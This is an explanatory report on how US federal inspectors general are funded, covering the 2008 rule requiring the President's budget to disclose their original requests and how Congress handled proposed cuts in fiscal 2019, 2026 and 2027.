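# Separate budget requests and resource autonomy for inspectors general

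## What is an inspector general, and where does its money come from?

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports both to its head and to the legislature. The IG's staff and budget make up an Office of Inspector General (OIG). The US federal government has 70 IGs in posts created by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They work in Cabinet departments, intelligence agencies, small boards and commissions, and a few agencies that belong to Congress. The President appoints half of them with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the rest.

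The model dates from the 1970s, when congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak audit and investigative units at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. A House committee recommended putting those units under one official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programs. Congress created that post in 1976, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 created 12 inspectors general on much the same pattern. The Senate committee behind the act wanted to end what it called an "inherent conflict of interest" in having auditors work for the people whose programs they audited.

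### What the office does

An office mostly conducts audits, inspections and investigations. An audit examines a whole program against set criteria, such as whether it complies with the law and achieves what Congress funded it to do. An inspection is usually narrower and follows less demanding rules on evidence. An investigation concerns a person, such as an employee or contractor accused of fraud. The inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs has used all three to examine how long veterans wait for care. Auditors reviewed waiting times at several medical facilities in one region, inspectors looked at a single facility in Alaska, and investigators examined whether staff at a medical center in North Carolina had manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling goals.

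Inspectors general recommend changes but cannot order them. By law, the agency head has six months to decide what to do about each recommendation.

Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, an inspector general at a department or large agency works under the "general supervision" of the agency head. But neither the head nor the head's deputy may stop an audit, investigation or subpoena, with some national security exceptions. Twice a year the inspector general must report on the office's work to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change the text. If the inspector general finds a particularly serious problem and reports it immediately, the head has seven days to send that report to Congress.

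### Why the budget matters

These rules protect an inspector general's decisions about what to examine and report, but they do much less to protect the resources needed for that work. An agency or a President can weaken an inspector general's office through its budget without dismissing anyone or disputing its findings.

Firing an inspector general at least draws attention, because in most cases the President must give both houses of Congress 30 days' written notice with a substantive rationale. That requirement did not stop President Trump from firing inspectors general in early 2025, although a federal judge found that the administration had acted illegally (Shuppy and Moller, 2025, *Fraud Watchdogs*). But the firings were public and led to a lawsuit. A President who proposes a smaller budget for an office does not have to send Congress a similar notice. The closest safeguard is a 2008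 law that requires the President's budget to show how much each inspector general originally requested.

A budget cut can also look like ordinary cost-saving, particularly when the rest of the agency is shrinking too, so its motive is harder to see than its effect on oversight. Piper, in *Weakening the watchdogs*, an analysis for the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, argues that an office facing a 28% cut will start fewer audits and investigations and take longer over the ones it starts, rather than do the same work more efficiently.

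The loss probably falls unevenly, because some work is compulsory. The inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security, for example, must evaluate the department's information security every year, and offices must audit their agencies' financial statements or hire someone to do it. Investigations are mostly at the inspector general's discretion, and the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) says that discretionary work is the first to be cut when an office loses a large part of its staff. If that is right, a cut does the most damage to the inquiries that an inspector general chose to open, which are also the ones an agency is least able to anticipate.

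### From request to spending

Inspectors general had to request money for fiscal 2026, the federal budget year that ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026, more than a year before it began. An inspector general sends the agency head an estimate, called the initial request, for the office's whole operations. It includes separate amounts for training and for the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), the inspectors general's shared body for standards, training and services.

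The agency head then draws up a budget proposal for the whole agency, including an amount for the inspector general that may be lower than the initial request. The proposal goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the President's budget. OMB can change the amount again. The President then sends Congress a budget with a proposed amount for each inspector general. Practice seems to vary somewhat. HUD OIG's *Budget & Appropriations* page, from the inspector general's office at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, describes the office submitting its own request to OMB.

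That budget is only a proposal. To provide the money, Congress must pass an appropriation, a law that allows the government to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. Congress may appropriate more or less than the President proposed. If it has not finished by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level.

Even then the office cannot simply draw on the full sum. OMB first releases the appropriated money to the agency in portions, through a document called an apportionment. An apportionment sets the pace of spending over the year, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, and may also carry conditions, according to OpenOMB, a website that tracks these documents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has called apportionments "legally binding decisions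 on agencies" in a letter quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments*.

OpenOMB's *Office of the Inspector General* page shows two successive apportionments for the Defense Department's inspector general for fiscal 2026. In the first, OMB worked from a continuing resolution and entered an annualized figure of $536,533,000. The President signed the full-year appropriation on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year, and OMB then replaced that figure with $511,895,000. The office had about eight months left to fit its spending to an annual total $24.6 million lower than the earlier one. Such a late change can disrupt hiring even if nobody meant any harm, because an office that does not know its budget until February has good reason to leave posts empty until then.

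The last step is spending the money, which most offices do mainly on staff. The HUD office's appropriation pays for all its staff and for travel, training, office space, supplies and contractors. Inspectors general choose their own employees, under the ordinary civil service rules on appointments and pay. Budget documents count them in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one year of full-time work, so two people who each work half-time all year count as one FTE.

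Under the U.S. Code, an agency head must provide the inspector general's office with adequate space, equipment, supplies, communications and maintenance. An inspector general may therefore depend on the audited agency for in-kind support such as desks and telephones, even when Congress has appropriated the office's money separately.

### Appropriations and assessments

An agency's power over its inspector general depends partly on which account holds the office's money. Since 1988, the law has provided for separate appropriation accounts for inspectors general at Cabinet departments and larger agencies. The agency head cannot move money out of such an account without following established procedures that involve the appropriations committees.

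At smaller bodies, such as boards and commissions, the inspector general's money is generally part of the agency's own account. The Congressional Research Service considers these offices more vulnerable to having their funds reallocated. Congress can add protections, such as requiring advance notice before an agency head moves money away from the inspector general.

Some financial regulators are funded by assessments, which are charges on the firms they supervise, rather than by annual appropriations. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks. In fiscal 2025 it collected $424.8 million in assessments, including $58.5 million for its inspector general, according to Briefly's *FHFA reports clean GAO audit for fiscal year 2025*. This funding spares the inspector general's office the annual contest over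 appropriations and the resulting delays, but the office still depends on the agency it audits to collect its money.

CIGIE is funded differently. Most of its money comes from its member offices, which each contribute in proportion to their own funding, and Congress has added small direct appropriations for particular purposes. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* lists a staff of only 34 FTEs, but many offices rely on it. Mike Ware, a former inspector general of the Small Business Administration, told CBS News that nearly 30 of them depend on CIGIE to host the websites where they publish their reports. OMB cut off CIGIE's funds in a 2025 dispute, even though a senior OMB official is CIGIE's executive chairperson.

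### How much money is involved

Inspectors general cost very little compared with the agencies they oversee. The President's budget for fiscal 2019 would have given 27 inspector general offices at 24 large agencies about 0.075% of those agencies' funding. Halving all 27 budgets would have freed less than four cents of every $100, so cutting an inspector general's budget can hardly make a difference to the agency's finances.

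Large departments pass on much of their money as benefits, grants and contracts, so almost any internal office will account for a small share of the total. The FHFA, a housing regulator, pays out no benefits, and its inspector general accounts for about 14% of what it collects. That percentage does not show that the office has nearly 200 times the resources it needs, or that other inspectors general have too little. A better test would compare each office's budget with its workload, but there is no agreed measure of workload.

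According to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress*, inspector general offices had a combined fiscal 2025 budget of about $3.9 billion and about 13,800 employees. The budget figure excludes the intelligence agencies' offices, whose budgets are classified. The budget works out to roughly $280,000 per employee, which also has to cover rent, travel and contractors, so a $10 million cut is very roughly equivalent to 35 jobs. The staff figure is somewhat dated, because the average Cabinet department's office was 19% smaller by the end of May 2026 than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service.

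The Defense Department's office has the largest budget, $529 million in fiscal 2024 according to Shuppy and Moller. The inspectors general as a group cost more than four times as much as GAO, Congress's own auditor, which received $886 million that year.

Inspectors general often defend these sums by pointing to the money they save. CIGIE counts $65.6 billion in potential savings for fiscal 2025, or about $17 for every dollar spent on the offices. About $45 billion of that total depends on audit recommendations, and agencies do not carry out all of them. The ratio is also an average across all the offices' work, so it doesn't measure how much an extra dollar would save or how much a cut would lose. It also leaves out the value of findings that can't be measured in dollars, such as a report on harassment at an agency.

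### The company counterparts

Companies have a similar arrangement. Internal audit is the in-house function that checks whether a company's controls, accounts and risk procedures work as they should. Its head, the chief audit executive, usually works alongside management from day to day but takes findings to the audit committee, the board committee that oversees the company's accounts, external auditor and internal audit. The chief audit executive therefore sits between management and the board, much as an inspector general sits between the agency head and Congress, and can face the same difficulty if the executives under audit also control internal audit's budget. One important difference is that an audit committee is part of the company, whereas Congress is a separate branch of government that decides on spending largely in public. An AI company could set up an internal audit unit to check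 whether its safety and risk controls work, separate from the teams that run them, and would then have to decide who sets the unit's budget.

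## Can an inspector general send Congress its own budget request?

An inspector general generally cannot send its own budget request to Congress. Congress learns how much each inspector general asked for from the President's budget, which must list the original request beside the amount the President proposes. An inspector general who sent an uninvited request directly to an appropriations committee would probably violate a separate law on how federal officials ask Congress for money.

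In 2007, a House committee approved a bill with a stronger rule that would have let inspectors general submit their budget requests directly to Congress. The full House replaced that clause before passing the bill, and in 2008 Congress instead required the President's budget to disclose the requests.

### How a request reaches Congress

The disclosure rule, section 406(g) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, covers inspectors general at both large departments and smaller bodies.

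In the initial request to the agency head, the inspector general must certify that the amount for training meets all the office's training needs for the year and justify any money for CIGIE, the council of inspectors general.

The agency head's proposal to the President must include any comments the inspector general has on it. Section 406(g) does not require the agency head to explain why the proposal is less than the inspector general wanted. The inspector general's comments at this stage can address anything, but they go to the White House and not to Congress.

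The President's budget must then give Congress the original estimate and the President's own figure for each inspector general. It must also include the inspector general's comments if the inspector general concludes that the President's budget would "substantially inhibit" the office from performing its duties. The statute does not define that phrase, and the inspector general alone decides whether a cut meets it. An inspector general who thinks a cut is harmful but manageable has no right to have comments included.

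Suppose an inspector general asks for $60 million, the agency head proposes $55 million, and OMB lowers the figure to $50 million. The President's budget must show the $60 million and the $50 million but can omit the $55 million. A committee can then see that the request was cut by $10 million, but not how much the agency and the White House each cut. This is a problem because the rule is intended to expose retaliation, and the agency under audit probably has the strongest motive to retaliate.

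Congress may not see an inspector general's request until several months after the agency head does, because the President's budget isn't due until the first Monday in February, about eight months before the fiscal year begins. Section 406(g) sets no deadline for telling inspectors general what the President will propose, although they need that figure to judge whether it would substantially inhibit their work. It also sets no penalty for a President who leaves out the required information.

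### What inspectors general can tell Congress themselves

The general rule for federal agencies, *31 USC 1108*(e), allows an agency's officers and employees to give Congress or a committee a funding request, a request for an increase, or a recommendation on the government's financial needs "only when requested by either House of Congress". Inspectors general work inside agencies, so this restriction applies to them too unless another law exempts them.

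The restriction binds officials, but either House of Congress can still request an inspector general's original estimate, the reasoning behind it, or a list of audits the office could not afford under the President's budget. The inspector general may then answer without the agency head's permission. Congress can also appropriate more than the President proposed, even if no one at the agency has asked for it.

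It is less clear who can make the request. The provision mentions committees as recipients of budget information, but mentions only "either House" as requesting it. Committees normally act for their chamber, so a formal request from an appropriations committee is presumably enough. A question from one member's staff would be a weaker basis for releasing a budget.

Subsection (e) also concerns requests for money, but inspectors general also testify at hearings, meet members and staff, and report to Congress on their work twice a year. In those settings, an inspector general can presumably explain that the office has stopped auditing a program because it lacks staff. The explanation starts to look like a funding request if it includes the sum needed to restart the audits.

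A stricter rule applies to an office that runs short of money during the year. An agency official may ask the President or Congress for legislation authorizing supplemental appropriations only with the agency head's approval. As written, the rule requires an inspector general who needs extra money for an unexpected investigation to get permission from the head of the agency under investigation, unless Congress raises the matter first.

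### The evidence of retaliation before 2008

Supporters of the 2007 bill argued that agencies were using budgets to punish inspectors general. In the House debate in the Congressional Record (2007), Representative Edolphus Towns, who led the bill through its subcommittee, said that some inspectors general who seemed too aggressive "had their budget cut or were threatened with dismissal", but he did not name them.

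The best documented case comes from the Smithsonian Institution, which the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform described in its report *Improving Government Accountability Act* (2007). Inspector General Debra Ritt said that the Smithsonian's head, Lawrence Small, had pressed her to drop an audit of senior officials' business expenses. She continued the audit, which found excessive spending, and Small resigned. Ritt resigned shortly afterward in response to cuts in her office's budget. The sequence is consistent with retaliation, but the committee did not report how large the cuts were, who ordered them or what reason they gave.

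The committee also listed the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and office space, among several agencies where inspectors general had faced challenges to their independence or accountability. It gave no details. During the debate, committee chairman Henry Waxman praised the agency's inspector general, Brian Miller, for reporting courageously on abuses, but did not mention Miller's budget.

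Most of the committee's other examples had little to do with inspector general budgets. At the Legal Services Corporation, the board considered dismissing an inspector general who had questioned its travel spending. At the State Department and NASA, inspectors general had allegedly blocked investigations to protect their agencies or the White House. A guaranteed budget would not have helped at the State Department or NASA, and might have made a bad inspector general harder to control.

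The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs concluded in its report on the *Inspector General Reform Act of 2007* (2008) that inspectors general had mostly been able to work with enough independence. But it also knew of several who had said publicly in the previous year that agencies had pressured them improperly or denied them resources, and it had received further complaints from several offices.

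This is enough to show that the risk was real, but it is little evidence of how common budget retaliation was. The case for reform did not depend entirely on its frequency. In *Inspectors General*, testimony to a House subcommittee, senior GAO official Jeffrey Steinhoff (2007) raised the more structural concern that inspectors general were subject to the budget processes of the agencies they audited. Under government auditing standards, a restriction on funds compromises an auditor's independence if it harms the auditor's ability to do the job. The standards do not require proof of intent, which would be very hard to find in most budget disputes.

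### From direct submission to disclosure

Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee introduced the House bill, H.R. 928, in February 2007. The version the committee approved that August would have let an inspector general send a budget request to OMB and the relevant congressional committees, as well as to the agency head. It would also have required the President's budget to list each request and compare it with the amount the agency head wanted.

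Specialists disagreed about the idea. In May 2006 GAO convened a panel of current and former inspectors general, federal managers, academics and congressional staff to discuss similar proposals. According to Steinhoff, the panel had mixed views on direct submission but thought every inspector general should have a separate budget line, including those appointed by agency heads, most of whom had no separate account. Steinhoff strongly endorsed some other parts of the bill but left this question to Congress. POGO, a watchdog group that supported the bill, acknowledged that separate requests might not seem so important for the larger offices in Cabinet departments.

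The White House threatened to veto the bill on October 1, 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General* (2007), the administration argued that direct submission would let inspectors general get around the President's "longstanding, and constitutionally based, control" over executive branch budget requests. It also opposed a separate line for each inspector general's request. Its other objections included the bill's limits on the President's power to remove inspectors general.

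Two days later Tom Davis, the committee's senior Republican, proposed replacing direct submission with disclosure. In the floor debate on the *Improving Government Accountability Act*, Davis (2007) said that having more than 60 inspectors general each send Congress a separate budget would be a "logistical nightmare". He also expected them to submit "wish lists" that ignored how little money their agencies had. He thought members of Congress would find it hard to approve less, because opponents could accuse them of being against oversight.

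Towns first said he opposed the amendment, then said he was not sure. He asked whether the President's budget would still show each inspector general's original request to the agency head. Davis said it would, and that he believed the bill's authors intended this. The House adopted the amendment and passed the bill by 404 votes to 11.

The *Improving Government Accountability Act* (2007), as the U.S. House of Representatives sent it to the Senate, contains no provision for inspectors general to report their budget estimates directly to OMB and congressional committees. The House had removed direct submission from the clause but kept the title "Direct submission of budget requests to Congress". A month later, the Congressional Research Service described the House-passed bill as if it still required direct reporting.

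The Senate committee worked from a bill that Senator Claire McCaskill introduced in November 2007 with Senators Collins, Lieberman and Coburn. The committee also relied on disclosure, because it wanted to protect inspectors general against "punitive budget cuts" while leaving agency heads and the President free to draw up their own budgets. The Senate's text replaced the House's, and President Bush signed it on October 14, 2008.

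| | House committee's bill, 2007 | House-passed bill, 2007 | Law since 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Congress gets the original request | From the inspector general, and in the President's budget | In the President's budget | In the President's budget |
| How Congress learns that a cut would do serious harm | The inspector general could explain it in the request | The inspector general tells the committees | The President's budget includes the inspector general's comments |
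| Which proposal the inspector general must find harmful | No such test | The agency head's | The President's |
| Whether Congress must see the agency head's figure | Yes | No | No |

The last change to the warning affected who delivers it and which cuts it covers. Under the House-passed bill, inspectors general would have told committees themselves if the agency head's proposal would substantially inhibit their work. Under the law, the warning reaches Congress in a document that the President controls. But inspectors general can now object to cuts that OMB made after the agency head submitted a reasonable figure, which the House-passed test did not cover.

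### President Bush's objection

Bush signed the act but issued a signing statement, a President's explanation of how the executive branch will interpret a new law. In *Statement on Signing the Inspector General Reform Act of 2008*, Bush (2008) objected that the budget section "purport[ed]" to control what the President's budget contained, including by requiring comments from inspectors general. He described budget submissions as recommendations for legislation. The Constitution lets the President recommend whatever measures he judges "necessary and expedient", and Bush said the executive branch would interpret the section consistently with that power.

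Four senators from both parties replied on October 30. In a letter that the U.S. Senate published as *Senators call on President to honor congressional intent* (2008), Grassley, McCaskill, Lieberman and Collins worried that Bush might not intend to comply. They wrote that Congress had included the section to stop officials from using the budget process to influence, marginalize or prevent investigations, and argued that Congress also needed the information for its constitutional work of legislating and overseeing the executive branch.

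Bush's statement gave OMB a reason to treat the required figures as optional, though it did not change the text of the law or say that he would leave them out. The section "Has publishing the request protected inspectors general's budgets?" covers whether later budgets have included them.

The constitutional objection seems weaker when the President must disclose an inspector general's budget request than when the inspector general sends it directly to Congress. A President who discloses a request for $60 million can still recommend $50 million and explain why, but can no longer keep the disagreement within the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service noted that the law already required separate budget statements for several other offices, including the White House drug policy office.

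### Would direct submission be better?

Cooper thought the complaint about 60 separate budgets was a misunderstanding. He described a colleague who believed each inspector general would send Congress a budget for an entire agency, when the bill concerned only the inspector general's own office. Sixty requests for small offices would not have been much of a burden for committees that already review the whole federal budget. The President's budget now has to include those 60 figures anyway.

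The worry that inspectors general will submit wish lists is more serious. An agency head has to choose between, say, more auditors and more staff to process benefit claims, while an inspector general can ask for auditors without giving anything up. Members of Congress who see only the inspector general's case might well approve too much. Disclosing the inspector general's original request does not really remove this problem, because an inspector general who knows that Congress will see it already has a reason to set it high. Direct submission might help if it came with a detailed justification, since a committee could then question the assumptions behind the total.

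Davis also had a broader objection. He wanted inspectors general to be part of an agency's management team, with some independence, and feared that they would otherwise become a "fourth branch" of government that only second-guessed decisions. This concern has some merit, because inspectors general depend on agency heads to act on their recommendations. But it is hard to see why a separate budget request would damage that relationship more than a critical audit report does.

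Supporters of direct submission wanted to prevent agencies from controlling the budget requests of the inspectors general who audit them. Representative Sheila Jackson-Lee said that the clause would deter officials from slashing an office's funding in retaliation for an unfavorable audit. Disclosure also deters such cuts to some extent, because Congress can see them. But a committee learns less from two figures than from a full request, particularly when the cut is too small to meet the "substantially inhibit" threshold.

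Direct submission also has some historical support. Before the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, agencies negotiated their funding with Congress directly. Congress later required the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads and other transport, to send it copies of budget requests at the same time as they went to the President or OMB. Congress therefore chose to create the single executive budget and has sometimes qualified it. These precedents don't settle the constitutional question for inspectors general, because most inspectors general work inside departments that answer to the President, while the commission was an independent regulator.

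Disclosure seems a reasonable compromise if Presidents comply with it and committees use it. It preserves one executive budget while giving Congress the figure it most needs, the inspector general's original request. Its main weakness is that the White House, which may have made the cut, also sends Congress that request and any warning about the cut. A requirement to send committees a copy of the initial request when the agency head receives it would fix much of this, and the President could still recommend a lower amount. Under either system, Congress could provide less than the inspector general wanted.

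### The later duty to report budget pressure

The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 added another route. Inspectors general must now describe, in their twice-yearly reports, any attempt by their agency to interfere with their independence, including through "budget constraints designed to limit the capabilities" of the office. The agency head must send these reports to Congress unaltered, so the complaint reaches Congress regardless of what the President includes in the budget. The reports can also cover problems that arise after the budget comes out, such as an agency's refusal to release money for hiring.

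The test for the 2016 duty is harder to meet in one respect, because it concerns constraints that the agency designed to limit the office, while a "substantially inhibit" comment requires only a judgment about a proposed budget's effect. An inspector general whose agency has cut every division by 10% may be able to show that audits will suffer, but will struggle to show that the agency intended this. The duty also refers to interference by the agency, so it does not clearly cover a cut that originated at OMB.

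## Has publishing the request protected inspectors general's budgets?

There is little evidence that publishing the requests has protected inspectors general's budgets. Congress has kept their funding roughly steady since fiscal 2024, even though President Trump proposed deep cuts. But Congress also rejected his cuts to domestic spending in general, so it might have kept inspectors general's funding steady even without the disclosure rule. The White House has also failed to publish some of the requests.

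Disclosing a budget request can help an office only if the White House publishes it and Congress then provides more money than it otherwise would have. Anyone can check whether the White House published the request and whether Congress provided more than the President proposed, but it is much harder to tell why Congress did so.

### Missing requests in the fiscal 2019 budget

In 2018, Democratic staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee checked how well the White House was following the rule. They worked for Senator Claire McCaskill, who had introduced the Senate's version of the 2008 law. The staff looked in the President's fiscal 2019 budget for the initial requests of 27 inspector general offices at 24 agencies, and compared each request with the amount the President proposed. They also compared changes in the offices' budgets with changes in their agencies'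 budgets, and collected comments from inspectors general on the likely effects.

The White House had left out the initial request for 16 of the 27 offices. POGO's *Knowing Their Worth* called this a violation of the 2008 law. The staff's count doesn't show whether OMB was relying on President Bush's signing statement or was careless. Unless a committee asked for those 16 requests, Congress knew no more about them than it would have before 2008.

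For nine of the other 11 offices, the President proposed less than the inspector general requested. The reductions totaled $97.4 million, or 7.6%, and two large offices accounted for about three quarters of that. The inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services requested $439 million and the President proposed $388 million. At the Department of Homeland Security, the figures were $184 million and $162 million. Both proposals were about 12% below the request. For the other seven offices, the reduction averaged about $3.5 million.

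The President's proposal can fall short of an inspector general's request without cutting the office's existing budget, but the proposal for the Homeland Security office did cut it. According to POGO, the proposal was $12.6 million, or 7.2%, below the office's previous budget, which must therefore have been about $175 million. The rest of the $22 million gap between the request and the proposal, roughly $9 million, was a requested increase that the President didn't propose. He wanted the department's own budget to grow by 8.8%.

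Government Executive (2018), a trade publication for federal managers, reported that the Homeland Security inspector general wrote that cutting the office while expanding the department "critically impairs" the oversight that the law requires. Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, objected to a flat budget because the President had proposed larger ones for the FBI and other law enforcement agencies in the department. Horowitz argued that his office could not oversee those agencies effectively if they kept outgrowing it. A committee can learn from such comments that an office expects to cover less of its agency's work. To decide whether to add $22 million, though, the committee would also want to know which audits and investigations the money would pay for.

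The staff's findings have several limits. The staff examined one year's budget, so they could not tell whether the omissions were new or had been common since 2008. They were Democrats examining a Republican President's budget, although anyone can check their count against the published document. They covered 27 of the 73 inspectors general at the time. A proposal below the request is weak evidence of retaliation, because budget officials turn down requests from across the government. The study came out in August 2018, before the fiscal year began, so it could not measure whether disclosure had led Congress to restore any money.

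### What Congress provided in fiscal 2026

Fiscal 2026 is a better test of how Congress responds because the Trump administration proposed large cuts for some offices and most of the final amounts are now known.

The biggest reversal was at the Justice Department. The administration proposed $107.0 million for the inspector general, which would have eliminated 140 positions, according to the department. Congress provided $149.0 million, about 39% more.

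Congress also gave the Homeland Security office more than the President proposed. A fiscal 2026 bill provided $258 million, $24 million more than his proposal and $38 million more than the year before, according to *Homeland Security*, a summary of the bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Lawmakers set aside $20 million of the office's money for additional inspections and oversight of detention facilities, and another $13 million for overseeing money the department received through a separate 2025 law.

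Other offices did not need Congress to protect their budgets. The inspectors general at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Energy Department and the Interior Department kept roughly level funding, according to E&E News' *Congress tosses IGs a life preserver*. At the EPA, the $43.3 million in the bill matched both the previous year's amount and the administration's latest proposal. Congress and the President agreed on that amount, so the outcome cannot be credited to disclosure.

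The increases also varied a lot. A Senate Appropriations Committee summary of another fiscal 2026 bill lists $694.1 million for nine inspectors general, only about 1% more than the President proposed.

The initial request from the Postal Service's office is also public, which allows a fuller comparison. The table below also includes the Transportation Department's office, which formally objected to the President's fiscal 2027 proposal. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

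| Office and fiscal year | Initial request | President's proposal | Congress |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Postal Service, 2026 | 306.7 | 263.5 | 274.0 |
| Postal Service, 2027 | 280.4 | 241.5 | Not yet decided |
| Transportation, 2027 | 116.5 | 104.8 | Not yet decided; 105 in a House draft |

In fiscal 2026, Congress gave the postal inspector general $10.5 million more than the President proposed, which was only about a quarter of the difference between the office's request and the President's proposal. The President proposed 1.8% less than the previous year's funding, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *USPS OIG FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, so the office must have requested about 14% more than the previous year's funding. Congress increased funding by about 2%.

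That result is consistent with committees making small adjustments to last year's budget rather than starting from the inspector general's request. It also gives some support to the worry in the 2007 House debate that inspectors general would submit wish lists, although a 14% increase may have been justified. In its next justification, for fiscal 2027, the USPS Office of Inspector General asked for only about 2% more than Congress had just provided.

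In his fiscal 2026 budget, the President contemplated abolishing AmeriCorps, the national service agency. The AmeriCorps Office of Inspector General complained that the budget did not address what the office would need if the agency survived, or who would oversee the agency's remaining funds if it closed. The office published its own request for $8,995,000, along with comments on the President's proposal. Publishing the request was probably more useful here than in an ordinary budget dispute, because Congress had no useful proposal to compare it with and would otherwise have had very little information about what continued oversight would cost.

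Piper concludes that Congress has not allowed inspectors general's funding to fall on average since fiscal 2024, but individual offices can still lose funding. The Transportation office's regular appropriation fell from $116.5 million in fiscal 2025 to $113.0 million in fiscal 2026, a 3% cut before inflation. Level funding also buys less each year as prices rise, and an office can lose staff even if its appropriation doesn't fall.

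### The fiscal 2027 proposals

The President's next budget, released in April 2026, again proposed substantial cuts. Piper calculates that inspectors general at Cabinet departments would receive 12% less on average than in fiscal 2024. The cuts range from 2% at Health and Human Services to 28% at Interior and Justice, and Commerce's inspector general would lose 21%.

The administration again proposed cutting the Justice Department inspector general's budget to almost exactly the figure Congress had rejected the year before. The Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance* lists $107.5 million for the office, down from $149.0 million. The office would lose 157 of its 560 positions, including 41 of its 146 agents and 15 of its 50 attorneys. The repeated proposal suggests that neither disclosure nor defeat in Congress deters Presidents from proposing deep cuts.

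The proposed cuts are smaller at some other agencies. The EPA office would lose almost $5.5 million of its regular funding, according to E&E News' *Agency watchdogs face steep spending cuts in Trump's budget plan*. The Treasury Department proposes cutting its inspector general's budget by 10%, from $48.4 million to $43.6 million, and attributes the savings to efficiencies. It expects $1.3 million to come from greater use of data analytics and most of the rest from employing 14 fewer people, which may not make the office more efficient.

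Piper notes that two of the offices facing modest cuts, at Health and Human Services and Defense, are led by Trump appointees whom the Senate had confirmed in the previous four months. The five departmental offices with the deepest combined cuts to budgets and staff had no permanent inspector general. This fits the theory that the administration is favoring its own appointees but doesn't prove it. Two offices are very few to draw a pattern from, and an office without a permanent leader may also be worse at arguing for money.

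Administration officials have previously called inspectors general corrupt and partisan, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump fired as Interior's inspector general, told the publication that an administration trying to fight fraud should give the offices more money. Both sides have a stake in the argument. Still, accusations of partisanship are a reason to replace or discipline particular inspectors general, but they do not explain why an office should employ fewer auditors.

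The Homeland Security office would lose nearly $22 million and 85 full-time employees, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. The White House acknowledged that the staff cuts would reduce the office's capacity for oversight and audits that Congress requests. The office would also lose $8.1 million of contract work, including cybersecurity testing, digital forensics for investigations and data analysis for inspections. These details are more useful to an appropriations committee than a general warning, because its members can decide whether to fund those particular services.

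Homeland Security also illustrates how delays in the twice-yearly reports can leave an inspector general with less opportunity to tell Congress about budget pressure. FedScoop found that when the administration proposed the fiscal 2027 cuts, the office had not posted a report for two cycles. Lapses in the department's funding had limited the office's work for much of the previous six months. FedScoop suggested that having to send reports through the department's secretary might also have contributed to the delay.

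### The Transportation office's objection

The Transportation Department's inspector general made the formal objection that the 2008 law allows. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Estimates*, the office told the appropriations committees that the proposed amount would "substantially inhibit" its ability to carry out its mission fully, including detecting and preventing fraud.

The office also disclosed more than the law requires. It had asked the department for $116.5 million, and the department agreed to the full amount, but OMB allowed only $104.8 million. Congress can therefore see that the White House, not the department the office audits, made the entire cut.

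The request also looks modest, since the office asked for almost exactly its fiscal 2025 appropriation even though pay and other costs had risen since. OMB's figure was 10% below that request and 7% below what Congress had provided for fiscal 2026. Piper describes the cut as 13%, probably because that calculation also counts money the office had been receiving under the 2021 infrastructure law.

The office planned to reduce its regular staff from 367 to 340 full-time equivalents. Of the 27 lost, 18 would come from the division that conducts audits and evaluations, eight from investigations and one from the legal team. The office publishes a 24-month plan with 65 new audits, so a committee could ask which of those audits it would drop.

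Congress's first response was discouraging. In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed $105 million for the office, the President's figure after rounding. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Transportation, Housing and Urban Development, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), this sum ensures that the office has the tools it needs. The full committee approved the transportation bill 34 to 27 on June 3 (*Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act*, 2026).

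The subcommittee was under some pressure to save money, because its bill was 10.4% smaller than the previous year's. But it gave the Transportation Department $1.46 billion more in discretionary funding than the President had proposed. Restoring the inspector general's full request would have cost another $11.7 million, less than 1% of that difference, so the members could have found the money if the objection had persuaded them.

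Congress has not made a final decision. On November 16, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its draft bills for fiscal 2027, including the one that covers Transportation. The government is running at fiscal 2026 funding levels under a continuing resolution that expires on December 11, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). Trapnell reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) that neither chamber had finished its work on the 12 annual bills by the end of November. Another stopgap seemed the most likely outcome, and the administration had reportedly suggested extending it to March 31.

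This delay protects the offices from the proposed cuts for now. But if the stopgap lasts until the end of March, the Transportation office will be halfway through the fiscal year before it knows whether it has $113 million, $105 million or some other amount to spend.

### Would Congress have protected the money anyway?

Congress would probably have rejected most of the fiscal 2026 cuts to inspectors general's budgets even without the disclosure rule. The administration wanted to cut funding for non-defense programs by 21% that year, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank. Congress instead increased it by 1.1%, a 1.8% cut after inflation. For most of those programs, no law requires the President to publish what their managers originally requested. Inspectors general would have had roughly level budgets if Congress had treated them like other non-defense programs.

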